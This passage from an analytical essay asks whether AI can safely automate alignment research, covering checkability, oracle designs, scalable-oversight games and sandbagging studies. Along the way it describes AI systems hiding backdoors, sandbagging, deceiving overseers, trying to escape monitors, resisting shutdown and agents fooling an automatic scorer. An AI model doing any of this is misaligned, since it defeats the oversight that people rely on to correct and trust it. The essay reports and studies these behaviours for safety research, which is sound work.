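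Critics replied that checking can be easier than making and still be hard, and that a fridge's hidden flaws hardly matter unless building a better one from scratch would be less work. Wentworth answered that people can't hand alignment over to AI if their survival depends on even one property they can't check. The critics' comparison is the right one for deciding whether to ask for help, but Wentworth's standard should decide whether to trust the result when a mistake would be fatal.

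How far a check can be trusted also depends on what goes into it. Let *g* be the share of an AI's proposals that are good and *b* the share of bad proposals that pass the check. If every good proposal passes, the probability that a proposal that has passed is good is

$$\frac{g}{g+(1-g)\,b}$$

If a reviewer accepts every good proposal and 1 per cent of bad ones (*b*), and half of all proposals are good, then 99 per cent of the accepted proposals are good. If only one proposal in a million is good, the share falls to about one in 10,000. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* considers a researcher who plans to read an oracle's proposals and reject the unfriendly ones. Wentworth's argument that few workable plans respect human values implies that the share of good proposals (*g*) is tiny. He may be right about all possible plans, but a system trained on human work doesn't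 choose among them at random, so its *g* could be much higher.

A dishonest AI targets *b* instead, by choosing whichever bad proposals are most likely to pass. Even honest mistakes can get through. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the error. Christiano answers that people can also get help from somebody who looks for the flaw, and that recognising a good criticism is easier than constructing the deception. The obfuscated arguments found in debate experiments are a serious exception.

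### From factors to theories of alignment

Christiano and Wentworth are both right about some outputs, and the table compares six.

| Output | What people check | Against what | What can slip past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorisation | The product | Arithmetic | What somebody will do with the factors |
| Machine-checked proof | Every step | A formal statement of the theorem | A statement that doesn't mean what people intended |
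| Drug candidate | Its effects on patients | The benefits and harms that a trial measures | Rare or late harm |
| Software | The code, and how it behaves in tests | Written requirements | A backdoor that opens on an untested input |
| Economic policy | Prices, jobs and so on | An estimate of what would have happened otherwise | Slow effects, and effects that look like something else |
| Theory of alignment | Arguments, and results on weaker systems | No agreed definition of success | A failure that appears only in more capable systems |

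To factor 1,022,117 by hand, a person could try each prime number in turn and would succeed at the 169th, which is 1,009. Checking that 1,009 × 1,013 = 1,022,117 takes one multiplication, which would expose any wrong factors. But this check doesn't cover what someone could do with the right ones. Much of the world's encryption relies on similar numbers hundreds of digits long, and anyone who had the factors could read other people's messages.

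It is just as hard to get an invalid step past a proof checker. The weak point is the formal statement, as it was for some of the proofs of 2026.

Drug trials are strong evidence for Christiano's view, because they can show that a molecule works when nobody knows why. They are weaker at ruling out harm. If a drug injures one patient in 10,000, there is a 74 per cent chance that nobody in a trial of 3,000 people will be injured by it (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰). Society tolerates this because regulators can withdraw a drug, which nobody could do with a machine that had started copying itself.

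Testing protects even less against a hidden malfunction in software. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. Testing them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years, and a backdoor could be triggered by just one of them. Formal verification covers every input, but somebody has to write down exactly what the program should do, which can be as much work as writing the program.

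Nobody can compare a country under an economic policy with the same country without it. A theory of alignment is even harder to test, because running the system it is meant for may be unsafe unless the theory is right.

### Restricting the answers

If people can't check everything an AI might tell them, they could limit what it can gain by lying or how much it can tell them. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, developed one design of each kind. They assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and could get itself released by giving the right answer.

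Their *counterfactual oracle* earns nothing when people read its answer. Occasionally, an "erasure" occurs, which means that nobody ever sees the answer and an automatic system scores it once the facts are known. The reward is

$$R=I_E\,S(F,o)$$

where *I*ₑ is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the quantity to predict, *o* is the oracle's answer and *S* is a score such as −(*F* − *o*)². Only unread answers can earn a reward, so the oracle has no reason to manipulate readers. Its best answer is its estimate of what *F* will be if nobody reads the prediction.

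Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When a prediction is public, a company earns 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for public ones. An oracle rewarded for accurate public predictions would score better by predicting 10.5, because the company would then earn 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Publishing that prediction would make it true, which is the kind of influence the design is meant to prevent.

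The restriction is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that stop being true once people have read them. It proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning.

The method works only if an automatic system can score the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain that an oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if someone actually tests the treatment after an erasure. To score the design of a new machine, the automatic system would have to build and test the machine without any human having read the plans. The method therefore suits forecasts much better than inventions.

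The *low-bandwidth oracle* chooses from a short list of answers that people consider safe, and its reward depends only on that one answer. For example, it could pick the most promising of 32 research projects, which takes 5 bits. The sponsors would fund its choice along with a project picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. If they wanted one of 1,024 answers, they might ask two oracles for 5 bits each, but each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message unless people can verify the first half before they ask for the second.

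This design avoids the coupling, but only because the oracle can't suggest anything that people haven't already put on the list. It could still save them from spending years on 31 worse projects. Neither design prevents a breakout, because both depend on the oracle being able to affect the world only through its answers.

### Weaker judges and stronger systems

People could also have one AI check another. Yudkowsky expects this to fail once both are advanced enough to make a deal. In his example, an AI that designs nanomachines hides the code for a new superintelligence in its design. The superintelligence would divide the universe between the designer and the checker, so a checker able to understand the code would have a reason to approve the design. This problem doesn't arise with a checker of about human level, but such a checker might miss the hidden code.

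Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often weaker overseers succeed. They had language models play four games in which a guard tries to detect or stop an opponent, and rated both sides on the Elo scale used in chess. The guard wins with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

where *E*_G and *E*_H are the guard's and the opponent's ratings for that game. A guard rated 400 points lower wins one time in eleven. To measure general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then estimated how skill at each game rises with general ability.

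| Game | Guard's job | Guard's success at a 400-point gap in general ability | Side that gains more from general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the one secret killer | 13.5% | Guard |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side | 51.7% | Guard |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots a hidden malfunction in a program | 10.0% | Opponent |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping, in a role-played story | 9.4% | Guard |

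A judge tossing a coin would get half the debates right, so oversight adds almost nothing at this gap, even in the best case. These rates already assume the best number of intermediate steps, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next.

Intermediate steps help only if the game favours the guard. Suppose that both sides' skill rises point for point with general ability, and that the guard has a 400-point advantage when their general ability is equal. One check across a 400-point gap in general ability then succeeds 50 per cent of the time, while two checks across 200-point gaps both succeed 58 per cent of the time. Without the guard's advantage, one check succeeds 9 per cent of the time and two succeed only 6 per cent, because every check has to work. Engels and colleagues also calculate the risk of using such a chain repeatedly. If each use had a 10 per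 cent chance of ending in permanent loss of control, a laboratory that used the chain once a year would have a 50 per cent chance of losing control within about six and a half years.

The games are a rough guide to real oversight. The opponents behaved badly because their prompts told them to, and their backdoors were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people. More capable models produced working backdoors more often, but their backdoors were no harder for the guards to spot. This is mildly encouraging about models such as GPT-4o, which are far weaker than those of late 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went to great lengths to fool an automatic scorer, though nobody had told them to misbehave. The researchers advise choosing oversight tasks that favour the guard and in which the guard gains more from extra ability. Factorisation is the extreme case, because multiplying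 the factors on a pocket calculator is enough to check the answer, even if a superintelligence produced it.

### Outputs that escape the coupling

People can check an output if they can specify in advance everything that matters about it and test for that. The factors of a number and formal proofs come close to meeting this condition, but nobody has named a factorization or proof that would stop a careless AI laboratory. People can also check work they could have done themselves with enough labor, because they have the knowledge to judge it. Examples include repaired software, repeated experiments and demonstrations that a model misbehaves.

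Such work is hard to check because there is so much of it. Suppose an AI repairs 100,000 programs and sabotages ten of them. Inspectors who examine 1,000 programs at random have about a 10 per cent chance of finding a sabotaged one, and they would have to examine more than 20,000 for a 90 per cent chance. Formal verification would save much of this labor, but people would still have to approve what each program is supposed to do.

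Demonstrations are easier to handle because one may be enough. If an AI finds a situation in which a leading model reliably tries to escape, sceptics can repeat the test without trusting the AI that found it. Such evidence could help bring about a slowdown, and verified repairs could close some routes to catastrophe, so together they might achieve much of what a gradual process needs. They would be enough only if governments acted on the evidence and the slowdown lasted, and they would not show how to align a more capable system. If aligning one takes an idea people could not have had themselves, they will have little to check it against.

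## Whether AI can do alignment research safely

Most optimists expect AI to supply some of the ideas needed to align a more capable system. In his first conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo said that a crux was whether AI could do this safely. Yudkowsky thought this work was more dangerous than engineering nanosystems.

### Dangerous subjects

Yudkowsky expected an alignment researcher to have to think about AI code and human psychology, whereas a nanoengineer has to think about molecules. Ngo asked whether the danger was that people would find alignment research hard to oversee. Yudkowsky answered that a problem is dangerous when solving it requires a powerful mind to think about a subject where harmful strategies then become easy to find. A system could use its knowledge of how to build minds to build itself a successor, and its knowledge of human psychology to mislead its overseers.

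He also expected about 98 per cent of the first workable safety method to consist of keeping a system from thinking about dangerous subjects it doesn't need. That method would be of little use for an AI alignment researcher, because its work is on those dangerous subjects.

How much psychology the research needs depends on its goal. Giving an AI the whole of human values might take a very detailed model of people, while finding out whether a network has learned to cheat on its tests takes much less. The precaution has also become harder to take since 2021, because the leading models already write AI code and have learned from enormous amounts of text about people. Keeping them away from alignment research does not leave them ignorant of either subject.

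An alignment researcher who read the conversation thought Yudkowsky had dismissed the proposal too quickly. She noted that she and Yudkowsky both considered alignment research productive for people to work on, but neither considered it productive to attempt a pivotal act directly. She concluded that there must be some range of capability, starting near the human level, in which a system could do superhuman alignment research but not a pivotal act. She allowed that the range might be so narrow that AI would cross it very quickly. For example, if capability doubles every four months, AI would cross a range spanning a factor of eight in one year.

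Her argument makes it likely that the range exists, but it doesn't show that the work could be finished within it, since people can make progress on a problem they will never solve. The top of her range is also the capability needed for a pivotal act, which may be well above the danger threshold, because destroying a city takes less skill than protecting every city from everybody else.

Another reader suggested a more modest use of AI. Mathematicians and alignment researchers tend to avoid approaches that depend on a statement that looks hard to prove. A very strong theorem prover would make such approaches practical to try, because checking an idea would take much less effort. Provers of roughly that strength existed by late 2026. They can speed up the mathematical part of alignment research, such as proofs about debate, but people still have to decide whether a theorem's assumptions hold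 for real systems.

### An automated researcher as a halfway point

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), develops the optimists' case in most detail. He uses Leike's term "alignment MVP" (for "minimum viable product") to mean an AI that safely does all the cognitive work of alignment research, at or above the level of the best human experts. Carlsmith used to ask how hard it would be for people alone to figure out how to build an aligned superintelligence. He now thinks this was the wrong question, because an alignment MVP is no harder to build and could then help with the rest. People might also be able to build the MVP but not the superintelligence on their own, in which case they could only succeed by building the MVP first.

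He adds that everyone takes a route like this for granted in research on AI capabilities. Hardly anyone imagines people building a superintelligence without AI first taking over more and more of the research. Christiano had argued similarly in 2022 that "AI smart enough to improve itself" is not a crucial threshold, because AI will get better at research gradually.

An alignment MVP may not be passively safe, especially if thousands of fast copies are running, so developers would have to rely on its motives, on restraints or on both. Carlsmith expects any AI able to cause a loss of control to be capable of top-human-level alignment research too, partly because a rogue AI would eventually need to align its own successors. If so, somebody would probably have a potential alignment MVP for at least a while before any loss of control.

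The word "eventually" limits what follows from this. An AI could take control by hacking and persuasion before it knew how to align its successors, then spend decades working on that problem. In July 2026, agents were already good at breaking into companies, but nobody had shown that they could do conceptual research on alignment. An AI that matches the best experts can start the research but may not be able to finish it.

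Carlsmith distinguishes an alignment MVP from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer contribute to the safety or quality of the research. Before hand-off, the AI could work without waiting for people, who would read what it produces and step in when they see a problem. He also lists ways to fail that involve no treachery by the AI. The field is young, so there are few examples of good work to train on and few experts to give feedback. Developers may not do the tedious work of adapting a general model to the job. Even if they have an alignment MVP, they may give it too little time, computing power or staff.

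### Which research people can judge

Carlsmith thinks the most fundamental obstacle, apart from deliberate sabotage, is the difficulty of telling good research from bad. Developers train an AI on their judgements of its work, and even if they didn't, they would need those judgements to know whether it is improving. He distinguishes between evaluating the output, as when a physicist reads a textbook to see whether it is accurate, and evaluating the process that produced it, as when a student trusts the textbook because respected professors wrote it. Most real evaluation mixes the two.

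He then sorts research by how well people can judge its output. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Kind of work | Example in alignment | How people judge it | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising a score | Finding more of the backdoors that testers have planted in a set of models | They read the score | The method may work only on planted backdoors |
| Ordinary science | Testing whether a change in training makes models cheat less | They examine the experiment and repeat it | Models may have learned to hide the cheating |
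| Conceptual research | Arguing that a safety method will still work on a system smarter than its testers | They think about the argument and discuss it | A false assumption that nobody questions |

Carlsmith is optimistic about the first two because humanity has a good record of judging ordinary science, and he thinks a lot of alignment research is ordinary science. He is more worried about conceptual research, where having humans think about the work is a comparatively weak test of its quality. Alignment researchers still disagree about which existing work in their field is good.

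He proposes automating the empirical work first and using the results to make the rest easier to judge. AI researchers could run a huge number of experiments on methods such as debate, how training carries over to new situations, and how to detect schemers. People would then have better tools for assessing an AI's conceptual arguments, and better reasons to trust or distrust the AI making them. Experiments might also show that the problem is too hard to solve in time, which could persuade governments to stop.

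The order matters because the slowest part soon dominates. If a fraction *f* of the research can go *s* times as fast and the rest stays at human speed, the whole speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

Suppose that 80 per cent of alignment research is empirical and the rest is conceptual, and that AI makes only the empirical work twenty times as fast. The whole field then moves 1/(0.2 + 0.04), or about 4.2, times as fast. Even if the empirical work took no time, the field could move at most five times as fast unless the conceptual work sped up too.

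Less of capabilities research may have to be done slowly, so AI could speed it up more than alignment research. A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research* pointed out that people can ultimately measure capabilities by revenue, or later by the world's output of chips and electricity, but can only judge alignment with their own fallible minds. Capabilities researchers can also recover from a failure and try again. Suppose that at human speed, solving alignment would take eight years and building a lethal system would take ten, so alignment would be solved two years before the system was built. If AI speeds up capabilities research tenfold and alignment research fourfold, the lethal system arrives after one year and alignment is solved after two.

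Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that difficulties of evaluation also slow capabilities research, which gives companies commercial reasons to overcome them. But he admits that the solutions may come too late. The reader's comparison also suggests restraining capabilities research while alignment catches up, which Carlsmith supports for other reasons. In the example, limiting capabilities research to a fourfold speed-up would restore the original order.

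### How good the motives have to be

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that an AI can be trustworthy with a research project without being trustworthy with the whole future. He is replying to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that present methods give AI systems a messy set of strange drives that happened to score well in training, and that a superintelligence with such drives would leave nothing people value. Carlsmith, who announced in the same essay that he would soon start work at Anthropic, accepts much of this. He agrees that a system optimising extremely hard for even slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a world roughly worthless to people.

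He concludes that developers should not build a system with long-term goals of that kind, but one that follows instructions and refuses to do things like deceive its overseers or resist being shut down. Such refusals apply to actions, and they only have to hold in the situations the system meets. He compares this to software that classifies photographs, which makes some mistakes no person would make and can be deliberately fooled, but is still reliable enough for many uses. Likewise, an AI's notion of honesty might differ oddly from ours and still rule out every dangerous lie it has an opportunity to tell.

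In Carlsmith's account, an AI's incentives to go rogue depend on how satisfied it is with the best permitted option, how strongly it objects to the forbidden routes themselves, how much it fears a failed attempt, and how much it wants the power at stake. Yudkowsky and Soares concentrate on the desire for power. An AI that wants some power might still behave well if it objects strongly enough to every route to it.

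The photograph analogy is weaker for a system that searches, because a planner that keeps rejecting plans may find the nearest one to which its objections do not apply, whereas an ordinary photograph is not selected to exploit a classifier's blind spots. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, which alignment researchers call the "nearest unblocked strategy". How serious it is depends on how much the system searches. If one plan in a million is harmful but escapes the system's objections, the chance of meeting such a plan is about one in 100,000 when the system considers ten plans, and above 99.99 per cent when it considers ten million. The argument about motives therefore depends on how much search the research requires. Repeating known experiments probably requires little, but inventing a new theory of alignment may require a lot.

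Carlsmith also complains that pessimists treat a chatbot's bizarre behavior as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat millions of uneventful conversations as evidence that it is easier than they expected. When recent models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, he thinks they mostly did so for reasons that people can understand, such as finishing the task. His complaint is fair, and the Hugging Face attack fits his description of the motives. But good behavior in conversation is limited evidence of how agents will behave when they have a hard goal and a poorly guarded network. Carlsmith also says that depending on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives to refuse power "seems extremely dangerous", and that developers who have to do it should move on to something safer as fast as they can.

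### The client and the expert

Wentworth's objection applies whatever the AI's motives are. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) begins with a comedy sketch about an engineer whose client wants seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The engineer tries to explain that nobody can do this, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

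Wentworth thinks this is what normally happens when people hire someone to do thinking they could not do themselves. If the client is lucky, the expert knows what she needs and quietly ignores the incoherent parts of her request. The expert may also guess her wishes wrongly, or hand over work that looks right and hide its problems, which can be profitable. Or both may wrongly believe they understand each other. Wentworth expects the client's ignorance to be the main obstacle to handing alignment to AI.

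Critics replied that this argument proves too much, because most office workers are paid to think. Like Christiano, they pointed out that work is often easier to check than to do. One critic cited a contest that Christiano's Alignment Research Center had run for proposals on how to get an AI to report what it knows. An entrant could have had ChatGPT write and criticise proposals, and the judges would have scrutinised them as they did anybody else's.

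The example shows how to filter proposals without trusting their author, but the judges were experts, and the contest did not settle the problem. Wentworth's client is in a worse position than the judges because she has to act on the answer and may not know which parts of the problem matter.

Another critic objected that people who can't recognise a correct solution when an AI offers it can't recognise one of their own either, so they would be no better off doing the research themselves. A defender of Wentworth answered that people who want to leave alignment to AI are usually trying to avoid the hard parts, and so never learn enough to judge a solution. The critic said this didn't describe him. He wanted people to work on alignment now, partly because it would prepare them to automate it later.

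The critic is right that every plan needs people who can recognise a good answer. But unlike a client who receives a finished theory, researchers who solve a problem themselves learn which approaches fail and why, and they know that they were trying to solve it. Carlsmith makes the second point too, arguing that people usually have good evidence that a human colleague is sincerely trying to do good research, and that such evidence may be harder to get about an AI. Developers could reduce the client's disadvantage by having experts follow the work as it develops, though this would slow the work.

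### Convincing and wrong

Bad research could do more harm than none if it persuaded a laboratory to release a dangerous system. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), published by AISI, argues that this could happen even if no research agent is trying to sabotage anything. It examines a plan that starts with agents that write code, run experiments, design evaluations and attack models to find weaknesses. Under this plan, developers confirm that the agents are not scheming, which here means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. An agent that passes this test can still sometimes cheat on a task.

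Alignment research includes many "fuzzy" tasks that people find hard to supervise, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a system that nobody has built yet. AI agents could therefore produce a convincing safety assessment that is catastrophically misleading, and developers could release a misaligned system by accident.

Errors that all the agents share would make such an assessment look much better than it is. Suppose that a new model is as likely to be safe as not, and that ten agents each examine it in a different way. A safe model always passes, and an unsafe one passes each examination a third of the time. If the examinations are independent, ten passes multiply the odds that the model is safe by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an unsafe model has a flaw to which every agent is blind. Ten passes then multiply the odds by only about 10:

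$$\frac{1}{0.1+0.9\times(1/3)^{10}}\approx 10$$

The model has about a 91 per cent probability of being safe, whereas the laboratory believed the probability was above 99.99 per cent. A hundred more examinations by the same agents would barely change the 91 per cent figure.

A commenter on Wentworth's post thought that honest mistakes might be a bigger danger than bad motives, because an AI that doesn't care about its work tends to show it on easy tasks too, where people notice, while one that tries hard but isn't good enough at the hardest questions may give no such warning.

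Carlsmith's order of work partly addresses the problem of shared errors, because agents that do mainly empirical research could test their colleagues' methods on models with known flaws. These tests would expose many shared errors, but not errors about how the methods behave on more capable systems, where the assessment is least clear.

### Holding back

A misaligned AI might do poor research on purpose, either by inserting errors or by "sandbagging" (performing below its real ability). It would have reason to do this if it expected good alignment research to lead to its own correction.

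Developers can sometimes draw out abilities that a model hides. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Further training on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to restore full performance without the password. When the researchers could score the model's attempts but not demonstrate good ones, reinforcement learning often worked too.

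They warned that the method may be unreliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations, for example when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people training it. The locked models also did not resist the new training, as a scheming model might. The result is therefore most reassuring about empirical work at human level, where people can show a model what good research looks like and compare its results with theirs. In conceptual research, a laboratory might not be able to tell whether a model had failed to find an idea or had deliberately withheld it.

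### Smart enough to help, too weak to rebel

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the plan to have AI solve alignment fails at every level of ability. A human-level AI would be no better at solving alignment than people are, and an honest one would say so. An AI smarter than any human genius might solve it, but nobody should build that AI or trust its proposals before solving alignment.

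The part about human-level AI leaves out quantity, as the short argument against weak pivotal acts did. According to one reply to the book, developers don't need an AI more capable than humanity's geniuses, only agents they can trust with research projects lasting about a year. Those agents would be enough if alignment research is short of labor rather than missing an idea that humans can't reach. Nobody knows which is true. It's hard to infer much from the lack of success so far, because people have worked on alignment for only a couple of decades, and in small numbers until recently.

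Rogero (2025) argues in *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel* that "smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to successfully rebel" is an unstable combination at best, and perhaps an impossible one.

A researcher whose earlier comment Rogero had criticised replied that he did not think, and had never claimed, that AIs too weak to rebel could take over all safety work. He hoped to align systems just capable enough to do that work, which might be far easier than aligning a vastly superhuman one, and also to gain perhaps a few years of delay. Rogero answered that nobody knows how to give specific goals to any AI, weak or strong.

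If optimists like the one in this exchange are right, AI can solve alignment, but the AI that finishes the job is already past the danger threshold and has to be aligned first. He and Yudkowsky agree that, for this task, AI becomes dangerous before it becomes capable enough. They disagree about how hard it is to align a system that is only just capable enough. Weaker, passively safe systems could still do part of the research, and Carlsmith's plan to automate empirical work first would use them for that.

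*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, describes how an AI as trustworthy as the best humans might build a slightly more capable successor, which would then build another. Each system would only have to align one slightly smarter than itself, and may be better than people at interpreting a mind that resembles its own.

Smaller steps in capability make each handover easier but require more handovers. If each system is one and a half times as capable as its predecessor, a thousandfold increase takes about 17 generations. With a 2 per cent chance of an uncorrected flaw at each handover, all 17 succeed about 71 per cent of the time. Three tenfold steps would do as well if each failed no more than 11 per cent of the time. Smaller steps are therefore better only if they reduce the risk per handover enough to offset the larger number of handovers. They might,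 particularly if later systems can find and repair their predecessors' mistakes, but a flaw that makes a system act to preserve itself could also lead it to pass the flaw on.

In *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* (2025), Michael Dickens objects to any plan to have AI solve alignment, without relying on a particular way it could fail. He argues that a company with such a plan is admitting that the problem is too hard for its own researchers, doesn't know how hard it is, and proposes to rely on a technique that nobody has ever used. This is a good argument for slowing down, but it is less helpful for choosing what to do if development continues, because every other way of making a superintelligence safe is also untried.

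*Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* lists Google DeepMind and Anthropic among those with plans of this kind, but expresses doubt that companies will carry them out. OpenAI's record gives this doubt some support. In July 2023 it set up a "Superalignment" team to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's two leaders, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that it had struggled to get the computing power it needed.

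### Research by AI in 2025 and 2026

*AI for AI safety*, another of Carlsmith's essays, describes full automation of alignment research as going well beyond writing code to include generating ideas, criticising them, choosing and running informative experiments, and interpreting the results. Existing tests and company reports cover different parts of this work.

The most direct tests involve models with planted flaws. Anthropic trained a language model to exploit errors in the system that scored it, then asked four teams of researchers who did not know this to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams succeeded. In July 2025 the company reported in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that an AI agent given the same problem found the answer in about one in eight attempts, and in about four in ten when another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations.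 Models have improved a great deal since then, so the study is more useful as an example of how to run such a test than as an estimate of what AI can do now.

Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested more of the sequence. They gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a success rate, since agents that succeeded 78 per cent of the time would still fail twice in a row about one time in twenty. The pattern is more informative, because the agents managed the part that a computer can check but failed on the part that takes an expert's judgement.

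The companies report faster progress. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work in its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude does the work under human supervision, and Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. The speed of the increase matters more than the present level. If the figure measured researchers' time, and Claude did its share instantly, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74).

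That month OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. By OpenAI's own measurements, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

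These reports mostly concern research on building AI, and when a task is well defined, somebody has already done much of the thinking. They are still good evidence that AI can take over a large part of empirical alignment research, which uses the same code, computers and experimental methods. This was not clear in 2021, and it supports Ngo's position. The reports provide much less evidence about conceptual research, where Yudkowsky expected the dangerous thinking to be necessary.

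The people who judged these tests also had knowledge that nobody has about a new and more capable model. Anthropic's examiners knew what was wrong with their model because they had put it there, and the researchers who judged the agents' NeurIPS results had already studied the same questions. Laboratories could bring the tests closer to the real problem by using flaws that arose in ordinary training, which they had found by other means and kept from the agents, and by measuring how often the agents report that a flawed model is safe.
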